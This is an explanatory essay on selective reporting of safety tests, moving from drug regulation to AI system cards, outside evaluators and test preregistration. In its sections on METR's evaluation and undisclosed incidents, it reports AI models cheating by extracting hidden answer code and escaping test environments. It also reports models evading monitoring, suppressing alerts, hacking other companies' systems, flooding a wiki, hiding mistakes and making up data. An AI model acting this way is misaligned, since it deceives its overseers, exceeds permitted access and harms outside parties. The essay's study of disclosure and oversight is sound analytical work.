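A law that requires companies to publish every result can also discourage testing if testing is optional. In the example, a company that can hide a bad score has a good reason to test. It publishes a score of 60 or more and otherwise lets buyers assume 51, so buyers rate its product at about 69 on average, compared with 51 if it does not test. If the law requires publication and buyers trust companies to obey, buyers conclude from silence only that the company did not test, and they rate the product at 60. A company that tests can also expect 60 on average, so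 it has no reason to pay for the test.

In 1994, Steven Shavell analyzed how disclosure rules affect the decision to gather information, and in 2012 he and Mitchell Polinsky applied the analysis to product risks. They found that mandatory disclosure gives consumers more of what companies already know, but that companies learn more when disclosure is voluntary, so either rule can be better. The two rules are equivalent under strict liability, where a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it was careful.

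Penalties for concealing known risks can also discourage testing, as the PFOA case suggests. According to the drug bulletin Prescrire, a Bayer executive said that a company that looks less for bad news has less evidence of it. Drug regulators avoid much of this problem before approval by requiring tests. After approval, companies choose many of their own safety studies, and the regulator may not know a study exists.

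### Bayer's unreported study of Trasylol

Surgeons used Bayer's drug Trasylol (aprotinin) to reduce bleeding during heart surgery. A study published in January 2006 linked it to kidney failure, heart attacks and strokes. The FDA began a safety review and scheduled a public meeting of its outside advisers for September 21.

Bayer hired a research company, i3 Drug Safety, to examine the same question using hospital records. *Trasylol Fiasco* (Pringle, 2008), a hostile account of Bayer's conduct, quotes extensively from an investigation by a law firm Bayer had hired. Bayer first approached i3 on February 1. Bayer's managers agreed to tell the FDA about the study, but did not mention it in a June conference call, at a July meeting or in the document they submitted in August. Two Bayer employees received the preliminary results by September 14.

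The study covered 67,000 patients, 30,000 of whom had received Trasylol. Those patients appeared to have higher risks of death, kidney failure, heart failure and stroke, according to FDA's *Aprotinin Injection (marketed as Trasylol)*. Nobody mentioned the study at the September meeting. Eighteen advisers voted that the evidence supported acceptable safety and effectiveness, and one abstained. Bayer's *FDA Advisory Committee Strongly Endorses Use of Trasylol® in CABG Surgery Patients* (2006) announced the vote the same day.

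The next day Alexander Walker, who led the study at i3, asked Bayer why it had not mentioned the results. The FDA learned of them on September 27. In its notice, the agency says Bayer told it about the results, but MM+M's *Bayer suspends two in drug safety investigation* reports that Walker did.

Bayer later said that the two employees had doubts about the study's methods and considered disclosure premature. It called its failure to mention the study "regrettable human error". The doubts were reasonable, since doctors had chosen who got Trasylol and may have given it to sicker patients. But Bayer could have told the FDA that the study was under way without vouching for its results. One of the two employees told the investigators that he had asked a senior colleague several times why the FDA did not know about the study. He said the colleague answered that the regulations did not require disclosure.

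FDA advisers voted in 2006 without evidence directly relevant to their decision, though the study might not have changed the vote. A year later, after the results had become public, advisers still recommended keeping the drug on the market, according to a Bayer press release. US marketing stopped only in November 2007, after researchers had halted a Canadian trial with similar findings. Duke Health's *Study Confirms Cardiac Surgery Drug Increases Death Rate* describes a larger study that also found more deaths and kidney damage.

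Bayer responded by extending its internal review of study plans to studies of this kind. This would help the company keep track of them, but the FDA also needs a list of these studies. In *Dangerous deception*, Avorn (2006) recommended publicly funded evaluations of drug safety, whose results the company would not control.

### The FDA's refusal letters

If the FDA decides it cannot approve a drug in its current form, it sends the company a complete response letter explaining why. Until 2025 the agency kept these letters confidential unless it later approved the drug, so American doctors and investors had to rely on the company's press release, if it issued one. The European Medicines Agency must publish its reasons for a refusal, according to Clinical Research News' *The Confidential Reasons Drugs Are Rejected by the FDA* (2015).

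In *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (2015), Lurie and other FDA researchers compared those press releases with 61 letters that the agency's drug center had issued between August 2008 and June 2013. They divided the letters and press releases into statements and looked for matches. The press releases mentioned 93 of the 687 reasons for refusal given in the letters (14%). BioCentury's *FDA study shows few public disclosures from complete response letters* (2015) reports that companies issued no press release for 18% of the letters, and that 21% of press releases matched nothing in the letter. Peter Lurie told The Rheumatologist that most findings of higher mortality went unmentioned.

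The 14% figure counts a minor request and a fatal side effect equally. The letters averaged 11 reasons each, and a short press release could reasonably omit some of them. Omitting a higher death rate is much harder to defend. Investors could not correct for the omissions, because a press release that gave two reasons looked the same whether the letter contained two or twenty.

An FDA task force proposed publishing the agency's complete response letters in 2010, but the agency did not do so. According to *An Incomplete Response*, a Life Science Leader column by the head of an advocacy group, later commissioner Scott Gottlieb said the obstacle was the staff time needed to redact them. In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 letters about drugs it had since approved. *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy* (Wicks and Butler, 2025) notes that most of these were already public. On September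 4 the FDA released 89 more letters, about pending or withdrawn applications, and promised to publish new ones promptly.

The agency has not followed that policy consistently. In April 2026 a law firm petitioned the FDA on behalf of an unnamed drug company, asking for advance notice and a chance to contest each release. The FDA stopped posting letters that month and confirmed the pause in July. Days later it posted 14 more, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters after 3-month pause* (2026). On October 2, in *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026), the FDA committed to being "as forthcoming as possible" about its reasons. On November 12, Liu's *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (2026) reported another apparent pause.

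The legal basis for publishing rejection letters is also uncertain. FDA regulations treat the existence of an unannounced application as confidential. BioSpace's *FDA’s radical transparency policy for rejections runs into legal uncertainty* (2026) quotes a former FDA chief of staff who considers publishing some of the letters "just not legal". The agency planned to propose a rule in October 2026 that would widen its power to release them, according to RAPS's *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads*. It has also asked Congress for explicit authority.

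Financial analysts quoted in BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* think companies have become more open about rejections, but one of them had not seen the change formally measured. Researchers could measure it by repeating Lurie's comparison using press releases issued since September 2025.

The FDA's rejection letters can contradict a company's account, but they give only the agency's side. After the FDA rejected Replimune's cancer drug in July 2025, the company's chief executive said that Replimune and the agency had agreed on the design of a confirmatory study. In its next rejection letter, in April 2026, the agency maintained that its advice had been consistent since 2021. Another company, Capricor, accused the FDA of misinterpreting its data. An outsider would need the correspondence to decide who is right in the first dispute, and the trial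 data to decide the second.

### Reasons for confidentiality

Companies object most strongly to revealing trade secrets to competitors. According to the April petition, the FDA's letter to Immedica Pharma had provided "a roadmap to competitors" on how to win approval. The concern is reasonable for manufacturing methods, which a company may have spent years developing. BioSpace's *Published FDA rejections point to manufacturing, data gaps as key stumbling blocks* (2026) describes an analysis in which more than half of the rejections involved manufacturing. Protecting trade secrets is a weaker reason to withhold evidence of harm, because a competitor cannot learn how to make a drug from a count of deaths.

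According to RAPS, lawyers also warn that companies will be less candid with the FDA if the public can read the agency's letters. But confidentiality has not guaranteed candor. Honda failed to send NHTSA warranty data that the agency would have kept confidential, and Bayer did not mention its study in private conversations with the FDA. These cases do not show how often confidentiality encourages companies to volunteer problems, because such disclosures rarely become public. A regulator could keep early discussions private and still publish test results and the reasons for its final decision.

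Patient privacy justifies withholding individual records, such as the case forms from Study 329, but rarely the overall results of a trial.

The public may also misread preliminary evidence. Someone who heard only that patients given Trasylol died more often might not realize that those patients could have been sicker to begin with. The FDA handled this well in 2006. Two days after learning of the study, it published the findings, explained this limitation and advised doctors to consider limiting the drug to patients who clearly needed it.

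### Reasons for publication

Outsiders can catch errors that a regulator or expert panel missed. A pediatrician's comment led Cochrane to reexamine its conclusions about Tamiflu. But publishing a document does not ensure that anyone reads it. The later heart attacks in the VIGOR trial were in public FDA documents from February 2001, while Merck was still sending doctors the original article. The FDA's refusal letters come in a zipped folder, and BioSpace found that readers often had to open them one at a time.

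Regulators may also lack the staff to check everything. The FDA had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026 (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). Outside researchers can do some of the analysis, but redacting documents for them also takes staff. The agency could require companies to submit a public version of each report with the confidential one, and check a sample for excessive redaction.

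Some critics worry that regulators are too close to the companies they oversee. *FDA budget proposal* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that user fees would supply $3.9 billion of the $7.2 billion the FDA requested for fiscal year 2027. This does not show that the fees influence decisions, but outsiders can look for favoritism only if they can see the evidence and the agency's reasons.

People outside the regulator often have to make their own decisions about a product. Doctors choose among antidepressants, and residents near DuPont's plant could have filtered their water. The advocacy group CSPI (2026) made 32 recommendations for greater openness at the FDA and judged that 13 needed only changes in the agency's habits or fairly simple policy changes.

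Publication can help companies too. Bayer now gives the public access to full safety studies that it used to submit only to regulators. One of its scientists explains that secrecy had made evidence-based discussion difficult. Bayer has an interest in praising its program, but the program shows that a large company can publish such studies and stay in business.

### When confidential disclosure is enough

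A developer can reasonably give its detailed evidence only to the regulator if four conditions hold:

1. The regulator has a list of every test, including studies the developer starts after approval, and the list does not depend on the results.
2. The regulator receives the full reports and data and has enough skilled people to check them. These can include outside experts bound by confidentiality agreements.
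3. The regulator's decision protects the people at risk, so they do not need the details to make choices of their own.
4. The regulator publishes the list of tests, a summary of the harms found and the reasons for its decision.

A drug's manufacturing process can meet these conditions, because the FDA can inspect the factory and patients do not need the recipe. The detailed earthquake simulations for a nuclear plant could also meet them if the regulator had the seeds and complete logs, because the plant's neighbors cannot choose how strongly the company builds it. The antidepressant trials did not meet them, because doctors themselves had to choose among the drugs.

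## What AI developers report about their safety tests

A drug company needs FDA approval before it can sell a new drug, but the developer of a frontier AI model (one of the most capable at the time) usually decides for itself when the model is safe enough to release. The developer also runs most of the safety tests and writes the public account of them, called a system card, model card or model report. This document typically describes the model's capabilities, the safety tests and their results, known limitations, and the safeguards the developer has added.

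Outsiders test some models too, including government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), but the developer usually sets the terms. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems handle long tasks on their own, described the terms of its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). OpenAI provided the final model, a version without guardrails, and the model's unedited reasoning. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post about the evaluation. METR understood that they would check only for confidential information, and it changed no conclusions at their request. But it warned that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that relied on private information, so the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

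### The choices behind a score

Many safety tests ask whether a model could help someone do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon. A low score is the favorable result, and a developer can get one by putting little effort into elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's abilities. A drug trial that is too small can miss a side effect in the same way. The score depends on the prompts, the tools the model can use, the number of attempts and the computing time.

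The developer also chooses the tests. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran 60,112 evaluations of six models on four safety benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks). The choice of benchmark explained about 33 times as much of the variation in results as did the software through which the models worked.

Another choice is whether to test the model with its safeguards on. With safeguards, a model may refuse every dangerous question and score close to zero, which shows that the safeguards work but not what someone could do after getting around them. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an analysis from early 2025, found that OpenAI had reported both kinds of test for its o1 model. Anthropic had reported results only for versions of Claude that seldom refused, and Google only for Gemini 1.5 with its safeguards on.

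The format of a test can hide an improvement in a dangerous skill. In the Virology Capabilities Test, models have to work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI used a format with one correct answer per question for the results in its o3 model card, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which developed the test, later gave both models a harder format that required them to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% and o1 35%, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025). SecureBio recommended the harder format only after OpenAI had published the card, so OpenAI's choice of format does not suggest that it was trying to hide anything.

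Question format also affects the results of tests of everyday behavior. Gringras gave models the same questions with and without a list of answers to choose from. On a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the models looked 19.6 percentage points safer when they wrote their own answers. The two formats required different scoring methods, so the gap shows how much a result can depend on the measurement and is not evidence that the models became safer.

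A score also means little without a comparison. In its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues compared its scores with those of human experts on six tests. The model beat the experts on three and may have matched them on the other three. One of the expert scores came from a harder version of the test, so that comparison overstates the model's ability relative to the experts.

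### Late, thin and missing cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a card. In 2023, it and other developers had promised the White House a report, including safety evaluations, on every major public release more powerful than existing models. Google said that it had tested the model before release and that more documentation was "forthcoming", but it had published no card by April 9, according to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025). The card that Reed and colleagues reviewed was dated June 27, three months after the launch. OpenAI's card for its Deep Research tool also came weeks late, and critics complained that Meta's report on Llama 4 was short and lacked detail. Even if a late card is complete and accurate, people have already been using the model without it.

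Reed and colleagues had helped write STREAM, a standard for what a card should include about tests of chemical and biological risk. They used it to assess the Gemini card and two others from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Two researchers usually scored each test independently, all three discussed disagreements, and the companies could object.

Sixteen of the 23 criteria were at least partly met somewhere in the three cards, but only eight were fully met. For their best-documented tests, the Opus 4 card at least partly met 11 of 23 criteria and the Gemini card at least partly met 5 of 19. No card gave a sample question, fully described its elicitation, or stated what results would have changed the developer's conclusions.

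The last of these is the most serious gap, because a developer that doesn't say in advance which results would count as dangerous can decide after seeing the score. Such a statement serves the same purpose as a primary outcome in a trial protocol. Anthropic did publish thresholds for individual tests, and OpenAI had internal ones, but neither explained publicly how it would combine the results into a verdict.

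These omissions do not prove selective reporting. A developer may withhold a test question about weapons for security reasons, and readers cannot tell whether a missing detail would have made the model look better or worse. The three cards were also among the most detailed of their time, so they are weak evidence about the typical developer. Reed and colleagues thought reporting had become more detailed over the years.

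*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published at release and 183 later sources, most of them independent. The developers' reports contained little about topics such as privacy and bias, and their coverage of bias and environmental impact had declined. In interviews, developers indicated that they often gave such disclosures low priority unless they helped sell a product or satisfy a regulator.

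*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a 2026 review by the Norwegian research institute Simula, examined how the card presents bad results. It compared the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The Anthropic card included AISI's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to undermine safety research tasks. Protection against prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document or web page take control of a model, had become weaker, as had the model's handling of self-harm risks.

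Anthropic disclosed all of this, but Simula objected that it did so "beneath a reassuring headline". If that is right, the problem is spin rather than omission. Readers can check the headline against the results in the card. Several of the strongest benchmark scores are harder to check, because Anthropic obtained them with internal software or settings that outsiders cannot use.

Simula found comparable safety regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5, and similar limits on transparency in the OpenAI and Google cards. It credited Anthropic with disclosing more than either company about how its models compared with competitors' and whether its training data included test questions. But Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about those questions.

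Chinese developers publish much less. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released from 2021 to mid-September 2026, according to The Indian Express. It could match a published safety result to a specific model for 31 of them (3.6%), and only nine of those models had a result available by launch. SemiAnalysis did not count general claims of safety testing.

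The nine companies averaged 95 releases each, probably including many minor models, so the 3.6% figure may make their reporting on important models look worse than it is. SemiAnalysis's more worrying finding is that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The companies may have run such tests privately, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American developers.

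### Choosing among scores

Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. Its rankings measure preference, not safety, but they provide a well-documented case of developers testing many versions before one score becomes public. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed about two million of these contests and found that a few developers could test many versions privately and release only the best. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. The Decoder reports that Google tested 10 and Amazon tested 7 in the first three months of 2025.

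LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for. Several of the study's researchers worked for Cohere, a competing developer, and LMArena said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. It estimated that choosing the best of 50 versions after 3,000 votes would add about 11 points to a score, and that the gain would disappear as new votes came in.

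That estimate is plausible. If 50 equally good models each received 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, chance alone would put the highest score about 14 points above the true score. But the correction depends on new votes, which a system card does not receive. If a developer picks the best of several safety results for the card, the error stays there unless someone repeats the test.

LMArena also dismissed a case in which one model, submitted twice, scored 1069 and 1054, because the gap was within the margin of error. That is correct, but it does not address the objection that a developer able to choose between the two scores can publish the higher one.

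LMArena promised to label some scores "provisional" until the released model had received 2,000 new votes. Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every score permanently, including those for private versions, which would let readers see how many scores the developer could choose from.

The Decoder reports that Meta later acknowledged entering a Llama 4 chatbot optimized for the leaderboard. The ordinary version did much worse. Even an accurate score can be a poor guide to the model customers will use.

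METR had to choose between scoring methods when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 to estimate the model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

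| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Excluded those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range the tests can measure reliably |

METR published all three estimates and considered none of them robust. Publishing only the first would have followed its usual method, but readers would not have known that another scoring rule gave a figure more than 20 times as high. A developer would prefer the highest figure for advertising its model's abilities and the lowest for showing that the model was not dangerous. METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it.

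### Complaints that OpenAI broke its commitments

Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In two sets of complaints, the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, has accused OpenAI of breaking this law.

In February 2026, the Midas Project objected to the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards at that level to guard against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and the Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

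OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the report released with the model. It also said that its tests and internal experts had found no such long-range independence, though it had no definitive way to measure this. The Midas Project's strongest argument was that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. A developer that interprets an unclear rule after seeing the test results can choose the reading that allows the release.

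The September complaint was about missing results. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, said the company would assess each new model and assign it a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. But the cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra did not mention the tiers, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*.

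OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It had published assessments under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. The older framework may overlap substantially with the new one, but the Midas Project said it included no assessment of loss of control. OpenAI could have assigned the tiers without publishing them, and the dispute would then be about what the new framework required it to disclose.

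In February, the California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating OpenAI. On November 16, it sued the company after OpenAI's AI agents hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test in July. The state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about the safety of its development and testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The suit alleges unfair competition and public nuisance, and no court has ruled on either claim. OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified.

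### Incidents that developers keep to themselves

In September 2026, the Axios article *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, including models escaping from test environments and trying to evade monitoring. According to Mother Jones, Axios's sources said that most of the results were not public and most were not known to have caused tangible harm.

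The number of incidents is hard to interpret without the number of tests. Anthropic disclosed in its card for Claude Opus 5.5 that the model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents*. Those runs were designed to provoke bad behavior, and the model could not complete the task any other way. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts, so a developer could have thousands of unpublished incidents and still have reported the rate honestly.

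A summary rate is not enough when an incident affects people outside the company. In early September, outside researchers described about 17,000 posts they had found on a long-dormant German software wiki. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks.

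OpenAI had signed a European code of practice with deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. But The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a wiki full of agents' posts does not clearly fit either category. On September 16 OpenAI said it would investigate and report cases of misalignment, behavior that goes against what people intended. It disclosed six examples, in which models had hidden mistakes, made up data or moved files onto the open internet.

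OpenAI was slow to give warning in at least one serious case. After its agents got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, a government agency, and reached non-public files, OpenAI took 84 days to notify the agency, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*. The agency could have used an earlier warning to secure its system, whatever OpenAI later told the public.

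Developers do publish damaging findings. In August, OpenAI reported that it had inadvertently trained the models involved in the Hugging Face attack to cheat and to communicate with each other. In October, it reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research showing that more capable models were harder to supervise. METR was also somewhat reassured by the incidents OpenAI had shared with it, because they showed that OpenAI's monitoring could catch misbehavior.

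California's attorney general cited the October and November findings in his lawsuit, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI had also told his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Developers may become more reluctant to publish such findings if the findings end up in court. But hiding them is also risky, because a lawsuit can force a company to hand over its internal documents, as happened to Merck and DuPont.

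### Reading a card without a list of tests

No outsider has a complete list of the safety tests that AI developers have run. Turner's team could count the unpublished antidepressant trials because the FDA's files listed them all. Without such a list for AI, outsiders can't tell what share of safety tests developers leave out of their cards, or whether the missing results are worse than the published ones. SemiAnalysis counted models rather than tests, so a model with no published result may have gone through many tests or none.

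Publishing damaging findings does not show that a developer has published all of them. Readers cannot distinguish a developer that found five serious problems and published them all from one that found fifty and published five. Fewer reported problems would not necessarily mean a safer model. METR said it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because the models might have learned to avoid detection.

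A reader can still work out some of the tests a developer ran. Comparing a new card with the developer's earlier ones, as Simula did, may show that a test has disappeared. The developer may have had a good reason to drop it, such as every recent model getting nearly full marks, so a reader can ask for the latest score before concluding that the developer hid a bad result. Outside evaluators such as METR and AISI can check whether the card mentions the tests they ran. Neither method would reveal an unfavorable result from a test that the developer never mentioned to anyone.

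## Rules for complete reporting of AI safety tests

AI safety reporting lacks a list of tests, which preregistration could supply. The developer would record and date each test's design and pass criteria before the test starts. Preregistration of AI tests is still mostly a proposal.

### Registering tests in advance

In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose a general procedure in which an evaluation team states its goals, designs the test, and writes and registers a plan before collecting results. The team may change the plan later but must record and justify each change. The procedure mainly suits small and medium-sized teams without established methods, though Carro and colleagues hope large developers will use it too. According to *PREP-Eval*, the largest developers' recent system cards barely explain why the developers chose their benchmarks or whether they ran others.

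*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) offers a template that covers choices drug trials do not involve. Researchers record the exact model version, the full prompts, the limits on computing, the main outcome and the rule for interpreting it. They also disclose their pilot tests, so someone who tried fifteen prompts before choosing one must report that.

Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of estimates to shift toward an arbitrary number seen earlier. The versions differed in the model, the prompt, the treatment of outliers and other details. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none or the reverse. An extra version takes seconds and costs pennies, so a researcher can easily try many and report only one.

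Vaccaro wrote the template for behavioral experiments, but most of it would work for safety tests. For example, it requires a rule for handling refusals. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 dangerous questions and answers 30 of the other 60 correctly. The model scores 30% if refusals count as wrong answers and 50% if the developer excludes them.

Official guidance is voluntary and incomplete. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, invited comments on a draft guide, AI 800-2, until March 31, 2026. A practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, leaves out adversarial tests of safeguards and tests of AI agents, although it notes that many of its practices apply to agents. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so it does not help a developer decide which score is dangerous.

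There is little sign that developers preregister their tests. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined public records on 635 benchmarks. Its format has a field for a preregistration link, which was empty for every benchmark. This is weak evidence, because the paper's tool could have missed preregistrations. It is designed to gather published results and leave planning documents to other systems, which it does not yet connect to.

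The team found that about 96.5% of published results lacked at least one setting that an outsider would need to repeat the test. In 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had reported on the same model and benchmark, the outsiders gave 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers gave none. Such settings can greatly affect scores. The model QwQ-32B scored 76 on a benchmark according to one source and 12 according to another.

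### What a report should contain

Once a test is listed, its report can be checked for completeness. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk. Reed and colleagues applied this standard to three system cards.

| Group | Criteria | What the report should state | Choice this exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | 3 | The danger in question, the scores that would confirm it or rule it out, and a sample question | Setting the threshold after seeing the score |
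| Construction and grading | 9 | The number and format of questions, the source of the answer key and the grading method | Using only some questions, or a stricter scoring rule |
| Elicitation | 3 | The model version, the active safeguards and the effort to draw out its abilities | Testing a weak version, or not trying hard |
| Performance | 3 | Typical or highest scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs and results under other conditions | Reporting only the lowest run |
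| Comparison | 5 | How well people did, or why the developer did not test any | Giving a score that readers cannot interpret |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, expected progress, time for review and disagreements | Changing the decision rule, or rushing the decision |

No test has to meet all 28 criteria, because some apply only to human graders, some only to automated graders, and others depend on whether the test includes a human comparison. At most 23 criteria can apply to one test. A report earns a full point, half a point or no points for each criterion.

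STREAM does not require preregistration. A developer can earn full marks on that point by explaining what would have changed its conclusion and admitting that it did not preregister this. The standard also measures only the quality of the report, so a thorough account of a poor test can score well.

A more serious gap is that STREAM covers only the tests in the report, so it needs a register beside it.

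For outside evaluations, readers also need to know who the evaluators were and what they could see. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose that each report explain its methods, assumptions and limitations, and cover six topics:

1. The evaluators' expertise and background.
2. What they evaluated, and when the findings will be out of date.
3. How they did it.
4. Their access to the model, and their time, money and computing power.
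5. Who selected and paid them.
6. Who reviewed the work, and how readers can ask for corrections.

Staufer and colleagues graded 20 reports by developers and outside evaluators, dated 2023 to early 2025, on a scale from 0 to 2. The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what the evaluators tested, but only 0.35 for describing their access and 0.15 for describing their selection and payment. These reports predate the recent agreements on outside access, so current ones may score higher.

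### A sample register entry

The invented entry below combines these proposals. A developer wants to know whether its model could help a beginner fix failed laboratory procedures. The developer registers the test publicly and deposits the dangerous details with a government institute.

| Field | Public entry | Confidential deposit |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Registered March 2; first run March 9 | Computer logs of every run |
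| Model version | Release candidate 3, with a digital fingerprint of the file | Access to that version |
| Safeguards | Off | Method of removing them |
| Effort | 200 staff hours; web search allowed; fixed computing limit per question | Full prompts |
| Test | 150 questions, all used | Questions and answer key |
| Earlier trials | 12 runs on separate practice questions | Practice results |
| Planned runs | 10 | Transcripts |
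| Refusals | Retry three times, then count as wrong and report the number | Refused questions |
| Threshold | 50%, the average score of biology students | Students' answers |
| Decision rule | If the average of all 10 runs is 50% or more, add safeguards before release | None |
| Results due | At release or by April 30, whichever comes first | Same date |

In April the developer releases the model with a card, reporting a score of 47% and concluding that the risk is low. Without the entry, a reader would have little reason to object.

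A reviewer with the entry would first ask for all ten results, because the decision rule works only if the developer follows it. Suppose the model's true average is 52% and single runs vary with a standard deviation of 3 points. A single run then has about a 25% chance of falling below 50%. The lowest of ten runs has about a 95% chance, but the average of all ten has only about a 2% chance.

The reviewer would then check that the 47% came from a model with its safeguards off, and compare the fingerprint with the released model's. If the developer had trained the model further since March, it should repeat the test or explain why the change does not matter. The institute could confirm that the confidential questions and transcripts match the public entry.

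A dishonest developer could run the test first and register it only after seeing a good score. To prevent this, the institute could write the questions itself and hand them over only after registration. Each set works only once, so later models would need new questions.

### Access for outside evaluators

A register cannot show whether a developer's logs are true or whether the developer left a test off the list. Checking that requires access to the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. At the first, roughly the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, the near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more private information and examine the whole company. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception, but the methods for the top two levels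 do not yet exist. Several of the paper's authors work for organizations that evaluate AI companies or promote auditing, so they have an interest in demand for audits.

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Later that month, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord, voluntarily promising to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

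Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture, with which it already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had published an open letter opposing such commercial ties. Anthropic also pays Accenture for its work, which adds to the conflict of interest.

Anthropic's agreement with METR is stronger. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question, but it cannot veto METR's findings.

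Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier of access still need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio is in that tier and is reviewing the section on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports. If Anthropic can block a critical review, published reviews may have the same bias as published drug trials. Anthropic could reduce that risk by announcing every review when it begins.

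OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers' intentions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavorable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined.

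These terms are useful, but *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the AI commentator thezvi, argues that they fall short of Altman's promise. OpenAI offers less access than an employee has, covering only some internal resources chosen for each assessment.

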